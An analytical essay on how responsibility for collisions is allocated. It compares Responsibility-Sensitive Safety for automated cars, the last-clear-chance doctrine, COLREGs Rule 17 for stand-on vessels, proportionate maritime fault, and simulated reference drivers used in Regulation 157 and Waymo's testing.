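Suppose a red car drifts toward a yellow car that is driving straight ahead. The red car should stop drifting, while the yellow car's basic proper response requires no change. If the red car keeps drifting, the two collide even though the yellow car has followed every basic rule. Definitions 11 to 13 of the model cover this case.

The yellow car first predicts that the red car will keep its current acceleration, or stay still once it has braked to a stop. The paper calls this prediction naive. The yellow car then looks for an evasive maneuver, which is a path over a fixed planning time that avoids the red car's predicted positions and ends with the two cars out of danger. The maneuver is legal if it begins within the yellow car's basic proper response toward all other road users and stays within the model's limits on acceleration and braking.

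Under Definition 13, if the red car has failed to respond properly and a legal evasive maneuver exists, the yellow car must make one. It can brake, move away or do both, but it may not swerve into a third car to escape the red one. The duty can also fall on a car in front, which has to pull away if the driver behind fails to brake and the road ahead is clear.

The definition has two practical weaknesses. It gives the responder no response time, unlike the basic rules, so read literally it requires evasion the instant the other car breaks the rules. The prediction of what the other car will do can also be wrong. If a wrong-way driver is about to return to the correct lane, a responder who swerves into that lane to avoid a head-on crash may cause one, even though the model's definitions required the swerve.

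### Last clear chance, element by element

| Element | Last clear chance | RSS, Definition 13 |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier fault | The plaintiff was negligent | The other car failed its basic proper response after the danger threshold |
| Rule-breaker's situation | Helpless or, in some cases, inattentive | Irrelevant |
| Responder's knowledge | Saw the danger or, in some cases, should have seen it | The model assumes that the responder sees everything not hidden from view |
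| Opportunity | Time and means to avoid the harm | A legal evasive maneuver exists |
| Who came last | Decisive in theory | Irrelevant |
| Result | The responder bears the whole loss | The responder is responsible, and so is the rule-breaker |

The last row follows from the model's definition of responsibility, under which a car is responsible for a collision if it did not comply with its proper response. Definition 13 makes the evasive maneuver part of that response, so if the yellow car could have braked and did not, both cars are responsible. The model doesn't assign percentages of fault or distinguish a driver who brakes slightly too gently from one who never brakes. A court applying comparative negligence could use RSS to identify which drivers were at fault, but it would still have to decide each driver's share.

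Fault under RSS does not depend on who had the last chance to avoid the crash. RSS therefore avoids the difficulty that James found in the case of the deaf pedestrian, who could still have stopped after it was too late for the streetcar to stop. Under RSS, two duties can continue together until the moment of impact.

It also takes a position on bad brakes, over which English and American courts disagreed. A car must brake at a rate of at least b_min, and the reason it fails to do so doesn't matter. A driver whose neglected brakes can't reach that rate is therefore responsible, as under the English rule.

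In one respect RSS is closer to last clear chance than to comparative negligence. Suppose the donkey in *Davies v. Mann* is standing on the highway as the wagon approaches. The donkey isn't moving, so it breaks no rule about acceleration. Only the wagon driver can fail to respond properly, so he alone is responsible if he hits it. The model has no rule against leaving an obstacle in the road, so the owner's carelessness doesn't count, whereas a modern jury could give the owner a share of the fault.

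Definition 13 also covers only maneuvers that prevent the collision altogether. If a driver can't avoid a crash but could reduce the impact speed from 15 m/s to 5 m/s, no legal evasive maneuver exists, so the definition doesn't require the driver to do anything. In negligence law, by contrast, a driver who unreasonably fails to reduce the harm can owe damages for the additional harm.

### How much misconduct a car must expect

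The parameters in the distance formula are assumptions about how other people drive. A car following at 43 m relies on the car ahead not braking harder than 8 m/s². If the front car brakes at 10 m/s², it stops in 20 m rather than 25, and a rear car that brakes at only the required minimum of 4 m/s² will hit it at about 6 m/s. The front car is responsible because it exceeded the braking limit, even if it braked that hard to avoid hitting a child. But the rear car can still avoid the collision by braking at about 4.4 m/s², and Definition 13 requires it to do so. If it doesn't, both cars are responsible.

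Safer assumptions make traffic slower. If b_max is infinite, the rear car must treat every car ahead as if it were standing still, and the distance in the example grows from 43 m to 68 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject this because it would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set the values, which means deciding in advance which mistakes a driver may assume others will not make. Courts have decided this case by case, as with the Dutch cyclists. *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating difficult test scenarios, starts from RSS but replaces its deliberately cautious distances with ones closer to the physical limits.

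The model also allows different values for automated cars, which may react faster or brake better than human drivers. If the rear car in the example can reliably brake at 6 m/s² instead of 4, it may follow at 24 m. This shorter distance leaves less spare braking capacity when someone ahead does something outside the model's assumptions.

The parameters for pedestrians need care, as the paper's own figures illustrate. A person standing on a residential street, with a response time of half a second and acceleration and braking of 2 m/s², needs 50 cm of clearance. For a person running at 10 kilometers per hour, the paper gives a distance of roughly 15 m, but the distance formula gives only about 5 m with the same parameters. A car that entered the runner's path 10 m ahead would be responsible under the 15 m figure but not under the 5 m figure.

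RSS lets a car make two further assumptions to deal with hidden road users. The first is that they are not moving faster than a set limit, which depends on the road and on who has priority. The second is that the vehicles the car can see are responding properly to whatever is in front of them. Without the second, a car traveling at 30 m/s and able to brake at 10 m/s² would have to stay about 45 m behind any vehicle, in case something stationary was hidden just ahead of that vehicle.

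These assumptions can leave a crash without a clearly responsible party. For example, a yellow car follows a red car at a safe distance, and the red car hides a blue car standing still ahead. At the last moment the red car swerves around the blue car. The yellow car has traffic beside it and cannot stop or swerve in time, so it hits the blue car. The yellow car was entitled to assume that the red car was keeping a safe distance from anything ahead. The red car broke the rules but was not in the collision, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether they can blame it.

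This case is easier under tort law because a party can cause harm without being part of the collision. The homeowner in *Butterfield v. Forrester*, for example, was not near the pole when the rider hit it. If the red car had slowed for the blue car, the yellow car would have stopped behind it, so the red driver's carelessness was a cause in fact of the crash. The gap arises because the definition of responsibility covers only the two cars that touched. The model's proof still holds in the wider sense that there would have been no crash if all three drivers had complied.

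### Checking the model

The original proofs were written by hand. Roohi, Kaur and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Driving Vehicle Verification Towards a Benchmark*, restated the basic rules for a straight road precisely enough for proof software, and found several problems. RSS allows a car time to react to danger, but it assumes the car instantly knows every other car's speed. They argue that if a car uses the same safe-distance formula with slightly outdated observations, cars can crash even when everyone follows the rules.

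Delays also complicate the allocation of fault. The danger threshold may fall at different moments for two cars with different delays, and each car's duties start at its own threshold. Roohi and colleagues therefore left open whether every collision has at least one responsible party, even on a straight road with nothing hidden. In a dispute, each company might produce a log showing that its own car had complied.

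In *Slow Down, Move Over*, Strauss and Mitsch (2023) produced a computer-checked proof for two cars in one lane, driving in the same direction or toward each other. They also generated monitors that check whether a car's recorded motion fits the model. After a crash, such a monitor could help investigators find when a car left the permitted limits. The proof covers only lengthwise motion, so it doesn't extend to swerving under Definition 13.

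Others have extended the proofs to more situations. *Formal Verification of Intersection Safety for Automated Driving* (2023) describes an algorithm that computes the conditions a car must meet at an intersection. In *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023), Eberhart, Dubut and colleagues developed a logic for cars that switch to a simpler backup controller, and tested it on a car pulling over.

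Hasuo describes the five rules as a contract in which each road user obeys them and may rely on the others to do the same. On this view, a vehicle that follows the rules isn't responsible for an accident, so manufacturers would know where their liability ends. This argument is weaker than the proofs about distances, because the five rules are informal and Hasuo concedes that showing a car has obeyed them is not a theorem in the strict sense. A court could also find that a reasonable driver would have left more room than the chosen parameters require.

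### From a company's model to an industry standard

Regulators have not set the parameters, but an industry standard now covers the assumptions behind them. In April 2022 the engineering association IEEE published IEEE 2846 (IEEE, 2022), which lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behavior that a safety model for automated driving must consider. Hasuo notes that RSS featured prominently in the discussions that led to the standard, though the standard is not tied to RSS. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, covers how to decide which assumptions apply in a given scene and how to find suitable values for them.

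According to IEEE's working group, the standard does not cover errors in what a car perceives or predicts, and following it does not guarantee safety. Following the standard can help a company argue that it considered the right kinds of misconduct, but not that its car noticed the misconduct in time.

An amendment released in May 2026 added more scenarios and types of road users. The status report for that month lists eight voting members, all companies, including Waymo, Zoox, Nvidia and Uber (IEEE, 2026). Government agencies occasionally attend as observers. The companies whose cars will rely on the assumptions also vote on them, whereas the Mobileye researchers asked for public regulation.

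Three papers from 2026 treat RSS as a component that engineers can adapt. *From Operational Design Domain to Action*, which catalogs the driving skills that an automated car must demonstrate, proposes RSS thresholds as one option for the safety-margin measurements in another industry standard, SAE J3237. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* applies RSS to cars that hand some driving functions to remote computers. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* uses the RSS distance formula to space aircraft in urban air corridors, but notes that guaranteeing safety does not ensure that traffic will flow well.

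*Mind the Gaps* (Sartor, Wyner and Contissa, 2025) starts instead from the traffic code, translating some of the British Highway Code's rules on junctions into a form that both people and software can read. In its simulation, monitors record possible violations, and separate validators decide whether each one deserves a penalty or falls under an exception. This separation would help with the front car that brakes too hard to spare a child, which RSS can only record as a breach. However, the Highway Code leaves out numbers that RSS supplies. For example, it requires a driver at a stop sign to wait for a safe gap but doesn't define one.

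### Choosing between two collisions

Definition 13 gives no guidance when every available path ends in a collision. Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, describe a method for such cases, which they used at the self-driving company nuTonomy. Each rule scores each possible path by how badly the path violates it. A rulebook ranks the rules, and the car compares paths on the highest rule first, using lower rules only when the higher ones do not decide.

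In one of their experiments, ranking collisions by fault changes which vehicle a car hits. The car is traveling at 9.5 m/s when its planning software detects two vehicles about 12 m ahead, both approaching at 1 m/s. One is driving against traffic in the car's lane, and the other is in the opposite lane. The car can brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it can't avoid hitting one of them. If the rulebook treats all collisions alike, the car swerves and hits the vehicle in the opposite lane, because the longer path gives it more room to slow down. If the rulebook gives higher priority to avoiding collisions that are the car's fault than to avoiding those caused by others, the car stays in its lane and hits the wrong-way vehicle at a higher speed.

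The paper doesn't report the impact speeds. By a rough calculation from its figures, the car would still be moving at about 4 m/s if it hit something 12 m straight ahead, and one more meter of room would reduce this to about 3.4 m/s.

The obvious ethical objection is that the car accepts a harder crash so that its maker can avoid blame. In this case the choice can reasonably be defended, because the driver in the opposite lane has done nothing wrong and swerving would shift the danger to them from the person who created it. But that defense doesn't justify the whole ranking. Because the higher rule always wins, the car would accept any collision caused by someone else, however severe, to avoid even a slight one for which it was at fault. For example, it would hit a cyclist riding the wrong way to avoid scraping a parked car.

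A designer can prevent this by ranking harm to people above both kinds of collision and using fault only to break ties. In the nuTonomy experiment, the car would then swerve if the lower speed meant less injury. It is as much a political question as a technical one whether an innocent driver should bear a smaller injury to spare a guilty driver a larger one. Censi and colleagues argue that public regulation, rather than engineers, should settle such priorities.

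### Learning responsibility from human drivers

RSS sets duties by definition, and its parameters do not change with local driving habits unless someone changes them. Cosner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving*, instead estimate from data how much each driver does to keep a pair of cars apart. Their method, called responsibility-aware control barrier functions, starts with a safety margin, h. This is how much room the cars would have left, beyond a small minimum gap, if both kept their current speed and heading for the next second. Each driver must satisfy this condition:

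own contribution + (α × h + drift) ÷ N ≥ γ

The driver's own contribution is the effect of their steering and braking on how fast the margin changes. Drift is how fast the margin would change if nobody steered or braked, N is the number of drivers, and α is a constant that determines how quickly the margin may shrink. The term γ adjusts the driver's responsibility, with a positive value meaning more than an even share and a negative value meaning less. The γ values for all drivers must add up to at least zero, so that the drivers together do enough to keep the margin from shrinking too quickly.

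Suppose two cars are approaching each other and α × h + drift is −2. With an even split, each driver must contribute at least 1. If γ is 0.5 for the rear driver and −0.5 for the front driver, they must contribute at least 1.5 and 0.5, a 75/25 split. These percentages divide the effort needed to prevent a crash, not fault or the damages afterward. If the situation were more urgent and the sum were −4, the same values of γ would require at least 2.5 and 1.5, or about 63% and 37%.

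Cosner and colleagues trained a neural network to estimate γ from recordings of human drivers in Boston's Seaport district. They could not tell from the recordings whether a driver braked because safety required it or because he or she wanted to slow down anyway. Their method therefore favors the highest values of γ that still fit what drivers did, which assumes that drivers did little more than they had to. The network learned that a rear car is more responsible than the car in front, and that a car stopped at an intersection has to stay out of the way of one already crossing.

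They then tested the learned values in 120 simulated scenarios, against a controller that assumed the worst of other drivers and one that split responsibility evenly.

| | Worst-case assumption | Even split | Learned split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0.83% | 2.50% | 0.83% |
| Time off the road | 1.48% | 0.59% | 0.54% |
| Distance score | 290 | 309 | 308 |

The learned split was as safe as the worst-case controller and nearly as fast as the even split. But if the percentages count scenarios, the difference in safety is one violation versus three, which is too small to establish much. More fundamentally, the method learns what drivers do rather than what they should do. If drivers in one district rarely slow down for merging cars, the network will learn that they have little responsibility to do so, even though a court may find the local habit negligent.

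The researchers also used the learned values to analyze two crashes. In one, a car approached another from behind in an intersection and broke its constraint badly, while the other mostly complied, so they held the rear driver responsible. The second crash is closer to the cases last clear chance was made for. A driver turned onto a road in front of an approaching car. The model at first assigned the turning driver more responsibility for keeping the cars apart, but the values became similar as the turning car entered the lane. Both drivers broke their constraints, but the approaching driver kept accelerating and exceeded the limit by much more just before the crash.

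Cosner and colleagues concluded that the turning driver had been irresponsible but that the approaching driver was "ultimately culpable". They acknowledge that this interpretation is subjective. The formula doesn't require a single culprit, and the same measurements would support giving each driver a share of the fault. They blamed the driver whose violation was larger at the end, which fits the pattern James saw in the streetcar cases, where carelessness in the final moments looked worse than the carelessness that created the danger.

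## The rule for ships when the other vessel does not give way

Under Definition 13 of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a car must evade as soon as another car fails to respond properly. The 1972 International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea (COLREGs) instead require a ship in a similar position to hold its course at first and leave the other vessel to keep clear. They also specify when the ship may take evasive action and when it must.

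The U.S. Coast Guard's *USCG Amalgamated Navigation Rules International & U.S. Inland* gives the official text of the navigation rules. When two vessels risk colliding, the rules usually make one of them, the give-way vessel, responsible for keeping clear of the other, the stand-on vessel. An overtaking vessel gives way to the one ahead, and a vessel under power generally gives way to one under sail. If two powered vessels cross, the one that has the other on its starboard (right) side gives way. If they meet head-on, both turn to starboard and neither is the stand-on vessel.

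Lawyers used to call the stand-on vessel "privileged", which was misleading because holding course is also a duty. Practical Boat Owner's *Stand-on vessel* notes that the regulations give no vessel a right of way.

### Hold course, then may act, then must act

Rule 16 requires the give-way vessel to take "early and substantial action", and Rule 17 governs the stand-on vessel.

| Part of Rule 17 | When it applies | What the stand-on vessel does |
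|---|---|---|
| (a)(i) | The other vessel has to keep out of the way | Must keep its course and speed |
| (a)(ii) | The other vessel is apparently not taking appropriate action | May maneuver to avoid the collision |
| (b) | The other vessel can no longer avoid the collision alone | Must do whatever best helps to avoid it |

Under Rule 17(d), the give-way vessel's duty to keep clear continues throughout, whatever the stand-on vessel does or fails to do.

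Acting too early is a fault because the give-way vessel plans its maneuver around the stand-on vessel's expected path. For example, a give-way vessel approaching a northbound ship from the west may turn to starboard, toward the south, to pass behind it. If the ship has just slowed down to let the vessel pass in front, the ship may now be in the vessel's new path. Both captains tried to be careful, but their actions together recreated the danger. At this stage, a stand-on vessel is obliged to assume that the other vessel will take care, whereas the drivers in the previous sections were only entitled to assume this of others.

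The stand-on vessel can stop assuming that the other vessel will give way once the other's failure to do so is apparent. Rule 8 makes this easier to judge by requiring any change of course or speed to be large enough for another vessel to notice by eye or on radar. A give-way vessel that makes a series of small corrections may be avoiding the collision, but the other captain can't tell. Under Rule 34, the warning signal for such doubt is at least five short blasts on the whistle.

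The middle stage was new in 1972. Earlier versions of the rules required the stand-on vessel to keep its course and speed until the other vessel could no longer avoid the collision alone. For a large ship that turns slowly, that could be too late to do much good. The new stage lets the stand-on vessel act sooner but doesn't require it to. A court can still find that a captain who waited should have acted sooner, because Rule 2 preserves liability for neglecting any precaution that good seamanship or the special circumstances require.

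Rule 17(c) limits how a powered stand-on vessel may act to avoid a collision in a crossing situation. If circumstances allow, it should not turn to port (left) for a vessel on its port side. The give-way vessel may still turn to starboard (right), as it should have done earlier, and if both turned, they would turn toward each other.

### How this differs from last clear chance

The third stage, Rule 17(b), resembles last clear chance because the other side's earlier fault doesn't excuse a responder who can still help. But in *Davies v. Mann*, only the wagon driver could still save the donkey. Rule 17(b) applies when the give-way vessel can no longer avoid the collision alone, so preventing it may take both vessels. Unlike a car under Definition 13, the stand-on vessel must do what it can, even if that would not be enough by itself.

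The stand-on vessel must act to avoid a collision if it finds itself too close "from any cause", including its own crew's inattention. Not seeing the danger is no excuse, because every vessel must keep a proper lookout and failing to notice the other vessel is itself a fault.

The first stage, a duty to wait, has no counterpart in last clear chance. A wagon driver who slows for a donkey sooner than necessary wrongs nobody, because the donkey isn't planning its route around the wagon. A duty to wait makes sense only when the other party is also choosing a maneuver and needs to predict what the responder will do.

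### Turning "apparent" into seconds and meters

A human officer judges from experience whether another vessel's failure to give way is apparent. Software needs a test it can compute, and the usual starting point is the closest point of approach, the moment when two vessels would be nearest if both kept their course and speed. If r is the other vessel's position relative to one's own and w its relative velocity, the time until that moment and the distance at it are:

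t = −(r · w) ÷ |w|²

d = |r + t × w|

Suppose the ship heading north is traveling at 5 m/s. The give-way vessel is 1,100 m farther west and 1,000 m farther north, heading east at the same speed. In 210 seconds, they will pass only 71 m apart.

Eriksen, Bitar and colleagues (2019), in *Hybrid Collision Avoidance for ASVs Compliant with COLREGs Rules 8 and 13–17*, use these quantities to steer an autonomous surface vehicle, or ASV. (Their preprint omits the minus sign in the first formula, which would make every approaching vessel appear to be moving away.) The first of the system's three layers plans an energy-saving route around fixed obstacles. The second determines which rule applies to each nearby vessel and plans the next six minutes accordingly. The third handles emergencies and vessels that ignore the rules.

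The second layer treats an encounter as active if the vessels are less than 270 seconds from their closest approach and would then be under 900 m apart. The example meets both conditions. Since the other vessel has to give way, the layer stops treating it as an obstacle and adds a penalty for changing course or speed, so the ship stands on. The layer does this only once a minute, and in that time the two vessels in the example would get about 420 m closer.

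The third layer runs every five seconds and has no instruction to stand on. It maneuvers when the other vessel comes within the layer's own, smaller safety margins. Those margins serve as the threshold for both "apparent" and "so close", so the software does not distinguish the point at which it may act from the point at which it must. It also does not test whether the other vessel has begun to give way. It treats a vessel that is turning away late the same as one that is not turning at all if they are equally close and on the same predicted path.

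The second layer also has an emergency setting for when a vessel will come within a critical distance in under 20 seconds. This setting doesn't apply to stand-on encounters, although Rule 17(b) is about emergencies in those encounters.

### One vessel that gives way and one that does not

The researchers tested the system in simulations of the three encounters most relevant to Rule 17, using a model of an actual boat, the 8.45-meter *Telemetron*.

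| Other vessel's behavior | The boat's response | Closest distance |
|---|---|---|
| Had to give way and did | Kept its course and speed | 634 m |
| Had to give way but did not | Turned to port when its safety margin was breached | 186 m |
| Suddenly turned across the boat's path | Slowed and changed course to pass behind | 326 m |
| Did the same at closer range | Slowed, then turned to starboard to pass behind | 107 m |

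In the second encounter, the boat waited and then avoided the collision, which is what Rule 17 is meant to achieve. But it turned to port for a vessel on its port side. Eriksen and colleagues write that Rule 17 advised this turn, although Rule 17(c), and their own summary of it earlier in the paper, advise against it. The turn did no harm in the simulation because the other vessel never turned. If that vessel had turned to starboard at the last moment, the boat's port turn could have made a collision more likely.

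In each of the last two encounters, a vessel traveling parallel to the boat cut across from its starboard side, which formally made the boat the give-way vessel. The paper argues that the boat should not be accountable for a collision in these cases, because the other vessels created the danger by poor seamanship. The system had classified both vessels as safe until they turned, because their parallel courses put the closest approach far in the future.

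In the first scenario, the boat also had to give way to two crossing vessels, and it changed course slowly to do so. The researchers concede that a clear change would have been better. A human captain on either crossing vessel might have decided that the boat was not giving way and begun to maneuver.

All of this required knowing every vessel's exact position, course and speed. Outside the simulator, noise in radar data can make a vessel on a steady course appear to turn. In *The Branching-Course MPC Algorithm for Maritime Collision Avoidance*, Eriksen, Breivik and colleagues (2019) designed the third layer to handle this noise and tested it on the *Telemetron* itself in the Trondheimsfjord in 2017. They call it "COLREGs-aware" and complain that other researchers often call software compliant when it follows only some of the rules. The algorithm favors maneuvers that follow the rules on overtaking,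 head-on and crossing encounters, but it can depart from those rules when the other vessel fails to give way, and it then keeps a greater distance.

The thresholds also depend on the vessel. A clearance of 186 m is about 22 times the length of the *Telemetron*, but a large tanker can be over 300 m long. The third stage is even harder to compute because it begins when the other vessel can no longer avoid the collision alone, so the stand-on vessel would have to estimate how well the other vessel can turn. At 5 m/s, a boat that needs 50 m to get clear can wait until 10 seconds before impact, while a ship that needs 1,000 m has to start 200 seconds before.

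### Software that leaves out half of the rule

Many systems avoid these problems by simplifying the encounters. In *Spatial-temporal recurrent reinforcement learning for autonomous ships*, Waltz and Okhrin (2022) trained software by trial and error to steer a simulated 320-meter tanker. Their table of encounters includes one in which the tanker should stand on, but the other ships in the simulation move in straight lines and never react, so the researchers concentrate on cases in which the tanker has to keep clear. An agent trained this way gets no practice waiting for another ship to give way.

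It uses a continuous risk score instead of separate stages. The score rises as the closest approach gets nearer in time and distance, with each second counting as much as 1.5 m. Crossing directly ahead of another ship cuts the counted distance to a fifth, which discourages the agent from doing so. The score also includes the current distance between the ships, because two ships close together on almost the same course may appear safe until one turns slightly. This term would have flagged the parallel vessels that the *Telemetron* failed to anticipate.

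Always keeping clear is cautious around ships that never react, but around ships that follow the rules it brings back the problem of two vessels maneuvering at once.

*A COLREGs-Compliant Conflict Resolution Strategy for Autonomous Surface Vehicles* (Thakar, Agrawal and Sujit, 2023) describes a planner that has no step for a give-way vessel that fails to turn. The planner divides the water into squares and checks whether two vessels would occupy the same square at the same time. In a crossing, it sends the give-way vessel behind the other and leaves the stand-on vessel's path unchanged. If the give-way vessel did not turn, the stand-on vessel would continue into the collision. The paper demonstrates the planner with two small boats on a lake in Bhopal, both running the same software. Assuming that the give-way vessel will turn may be acceptable when one operator controls every vessel, but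 it is a poor assumption on open water, where the other vessel may have different software or an inattentive crew.

### From equal halves to proportionate fault

Maritime law divided losses between careless parties long before American courts on land did. The traditional rule split the combined loss equally whenever both ships were at fault. The US Supreme Court adopted this rule in the 1850s and applied it to a stand-on vessel in *The Sunnyside*, in its October 1875 term. A tug waiting on Lake Huron for a vessel to tow failed to keep clear of the *Sunnyside*, a sailing vessel whose crew had seen the tug but held their course too long. The Court found both vessels at fault and divided the loss. It reasoned that navigation rules exist to prevent collisions, so the tug's fault did not excuse a crew that could still have prevented this one.

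Equal division is simple, but it doesn't reflect how serious each fault was. The Collision Convention of 1910 replaced it with shares proportional to each vessel's fault, keeping equal shares for cases where the faults are equal or a court cannot compare them. For property damage, each ship is liable only for its own share, even to third parties such as cargo owners. For death and injury, liability to third parties is joint and several.

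The United States never joined the convention and kept equal division until *United States v. Reliable Transfer* (1975). A tanker had run aground near New York after a Coast Guard light failed. The trial judge found the tanker 75% at fault and the Coast Guard 25%, but the old rule still made each bear half the damages. The Supreme Court replaced that rule with division in proportion to fault. As under the convention, damages are still split equally when the faults are equal or cannot be compared.

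Suppose a collision causes $2 million in damage to the give-way vessel and $10 million to the stand-on vessel. A court assigns 80% of the fault to the give-way vessel for never turning and 20% to the stand-on vessel for turning too late.

| Rule | Give-way vessel bears | Stand-on vessel bears |
|---|---|---|
| Each bears its own loss, as under contributory negligence | $2 million | $10 million |
| Equal division | $6 million | $6 million |
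| Proportionate fault | $9.6 million | $2.4 million |

To reach the last result, the give-way vessel pays the stand-on vessel $7.6 million. Under the doctrine of last clear chance, if a court thought the stand-on vessel had the last clear chance to avoid the collision, that vessel would instead bear the whole $12 million. Proportionate fault fits Rule 17 better, because the rule never relieves the give-way vessel of its duty to keep out of the way.

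American maritime law can still make one party bear the whole loss. In *Exxon v. Sofec* (1996), a tanker broke away from its mooring off Hawaii. The captain got it safely out to sea but later neglected to check its position, and it ran aground. The Supreme Court held that his negligence could count as a superseding cause, meaning a later cause so independent of the earlier fault that it ends the first party's liability. Exxon therefore bore the whole loss of the ship. This doctrine applies much less readily to a stand-on vessel that turns a minute late, because the danger the give-way vessel created is still unfolding.

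### Ships without a crew

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted its first safety code for autonomous and remotely operated cargo ships in May 2026. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), the voluntary code took effect on July 1. The agency expects to adopt a binding version by July 2030, to enter into force in January 2032. The current code sets goals for safe design and operation, and ships under it must also comply with the IMO's existing mandatory rules. The master (captain) keeps overall responsibility even when not on board.

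Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, finds a contradiction in an advanced draft of the code, which defines autonomous ships as ones that operate without human assistance yet requires human oversight and control. This matters under Rule 17 because a master on shore can't approve each decision to stop holding course and speed if software recalculates the ship's course every five seconds. In practice, whoever chose the safety margins decided in advance how long the ship would wait before manoeuvring.

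Maritime law makes it easier to find a defendant. A claimant can often sue the ship itself, have it arrested and be paid from its sale, and the 1910 convention assigns fault to vessels. But a court would still have to decide what counts as the fault of a vessel with nobody on the bridge. If the owner took margins that were reasonable for a small boat and installed them unchanged on a tanker, the late turn would result from a decision made in an office.

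## Deciding whether a party could still have avoided the harm

Last clear chance, Definition 13 of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and the last stage of the ship rule all depend on whether a party could still have avoided the harm. The judgment in *Dotson v. Davis* was overturned for lack of evidence on this point. Computer simulation can now supply such evidence. An investigator reconstructs how everyone moved, replaces the responder with a simulated reference driver, and runs the event again with everyone else behaving as before. If the reference driver avoids the crash, the responder could have avoided it too.

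Whether a party could still have avoided the harm is a counterfactual question, and the answer depends on the reference driver used for comparison. Someone has to specify how attentive this driver is, when the reaction time starts, how long it lasts and how hard the driver then brakes.

### The competent and careful driver of Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers systems that drive a car within its lane on motorways. UNECE, the UN commission behind the regulation, requires such a car to avoid the collisions that a competent and careful human could prevent. An annex offers two simulated drivers for deciding which collisions those are. One reacts after a fixed delay, and the other anticipates. These are their parameters when another car cuts in:

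| | Fixed-delay model | Anticipation model |
|---|---|---|
| Starts to react when | The other car is more than 0.375 m from the center of its lane | The other car is moving sideways onto a conflicting path and the gap is too short |
| Delay before braking | 0.4 s to judge the risk, then 0.75 s | 0.75 s |
| Braking | 7.6 m/s², reached in 0.6 s, if impact is less than 2 s away | Up to 4 m/s² for a developing risk and 6 m/s² for an imminent one |

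Suppose an automated car is traveling at 20 m/s. A car in the next lane is 17 m ahead, traveling at 12 m/s, when it starts to move sideways into the automated car's lane at 1 m/s. The gap shrinks by 8 m every second until someone brakes. The fixed-delay driver needs this much of it:

| Phase | Time | Gap used |
|---|---|---|
| The other car is still within its normal wandering | 0.375 s | 3.0 m |
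| The driver judges the risk and moves to brake | 1.15 s | 9.2 m |
| Braking builds up | 0.6 s | 4.3 m |
| Full braking until the speeds match | 0.75 s | 2.2 m |
| Total | 2.9 s | 18.7 m |

With only 17 m, the fixed-delay driver hits the other car while still closing at about 5 m/s, so the collision counts as unpreventable. The driver in the anticipation model starts to react as soon as the other car moves sideways, and brakes after 0.75 s instead of about 1.5 s. Gentle braking at 4 m/s² then avoids the collision with nearly 2 m to spare. The two official models therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether this crash could have been avoided. Under last clear chance, the court's choice of model could decide who bears the whole loss. That choice would matter less under comparative negligence, because a jury could treat missing a doubtful chance as a small fault.

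*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) compared both models with real drivers. The researchers took 38 near-crashes from an American study that recorded volunteers' everyday driving. In each one, another car had cut in and the volunteer had braked in time. The researchers removed the volunteer's braking from a reconstruction of each event and let each model take over. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 would have ended in a crash.

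The fixed-delay model braked later than the human in 27 of the 34 events in which it braked, with a median delay of half a second. It crashed three times, each time when the other car was moving sideways quickly. The model takes as long to react to a sudden swerve as to a slow drift. The anticipation model never crashed, but it braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, once for a car two lanes away.

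The crash counts are slightly biased against the models, because near-crashes are by definition events in which the human avoided a crash. The differences in timing are harder to dismiss. Two thirds of these drivers were under 35, and Olleja and colleagues doubt that the group was more careful than average. A court that relied on the fixed-delay model could excuse a responder who missed a chance that ordinary drivers take. If it relied on the anticipation model instead, it could blame a responder for missing a chance that no human would have noticed.

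Whether a party could have avoided the harm also depends on whose abilities count. The annex to Regulation 157 acknowledges that an automated car may be able to prevent some collisions that a human could not. Under a human benchmark, a car that detects a hazard in a tenth of a second and then does nothing is excused whenever a human would have been too slow to prevent the collision. The last clear chance doctrine traditionally turned on what the particular defendant could have done with the means at hand, which for a machine include its sensors.

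UN News (2026) reported that broader UN rules of June 2026 require automated driving to match or exceed a competent human driver. Proposed guidance, summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would have manufacturers explain how they apply that concept and doesn't presume that any one approach is better. This flexibility is sensible for approving new technology, but a court should hesitate to let a company's own choice of reference driver determine whether its car could have avoided the harm.

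### Waymo's simulated human

Waymo, which operates driverless taxis, has built a stricter reference driver, a model of a human who is never impaired and always has their eyes on the conflict. Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) state in *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* that no such driver exists in the human population.

The model's response time, measured from when another road user first does something surprising, is longer if the evidence of danger builds up slowly. Waymo fitted this relationship to recordings of attentive human drivers, with people marking by hand when the surprise began and ended. The simulated driver can brake at up to 8.3 m/s² and swerve. According to *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022), the company adjusts how strict the benchmark is by choosing the response time.

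Waymo tested its software in simulations of fatal crashes that occurred in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017. An outside engineering firm reconstructed 91 of the 107 crashes without knowing who would use the results or why. Waymo then excluded vehicles and roads that its system could not handle, which left 72 crashes. In each simulation, the software replaced either the party whose surprising action started the conflict or the party who had to respond.

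| Party that Waymo's software replaced | Simulations | Crash avoided | Less severe | Not improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one who started the conflict | 52 | 52 (100%) | 0 | 0 |
| The responder | 39 | 32 (82%) | 4 | 3 |

The perfect score in the first row shows that the software would not have broken the rules, but not how well it reacts when someone else does. If the original driver ran a red light and the software stops at red lights, the conflict never arises. The second row is the relevant one for last clear chance. In the three cases that did not improve, another vehicle hit the responder from behind.

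In 20 of the 32 responder crashes that Waymo's software avoided, it never had to brake or swerve urgently, because it had kept to the speed limit or slowed early. Only 16 cases required an emergency maneuver. The software avoided 12 of those crashes, and a simulated human driver who was always attentive avoided 10. The six crashes that the simulated human failed to avoid all involved someone turning left across the responder's path. In three of them, the simulated human had not begun to react before the impact, so a real driver in that position would have had effectively no chance of avoiding it.

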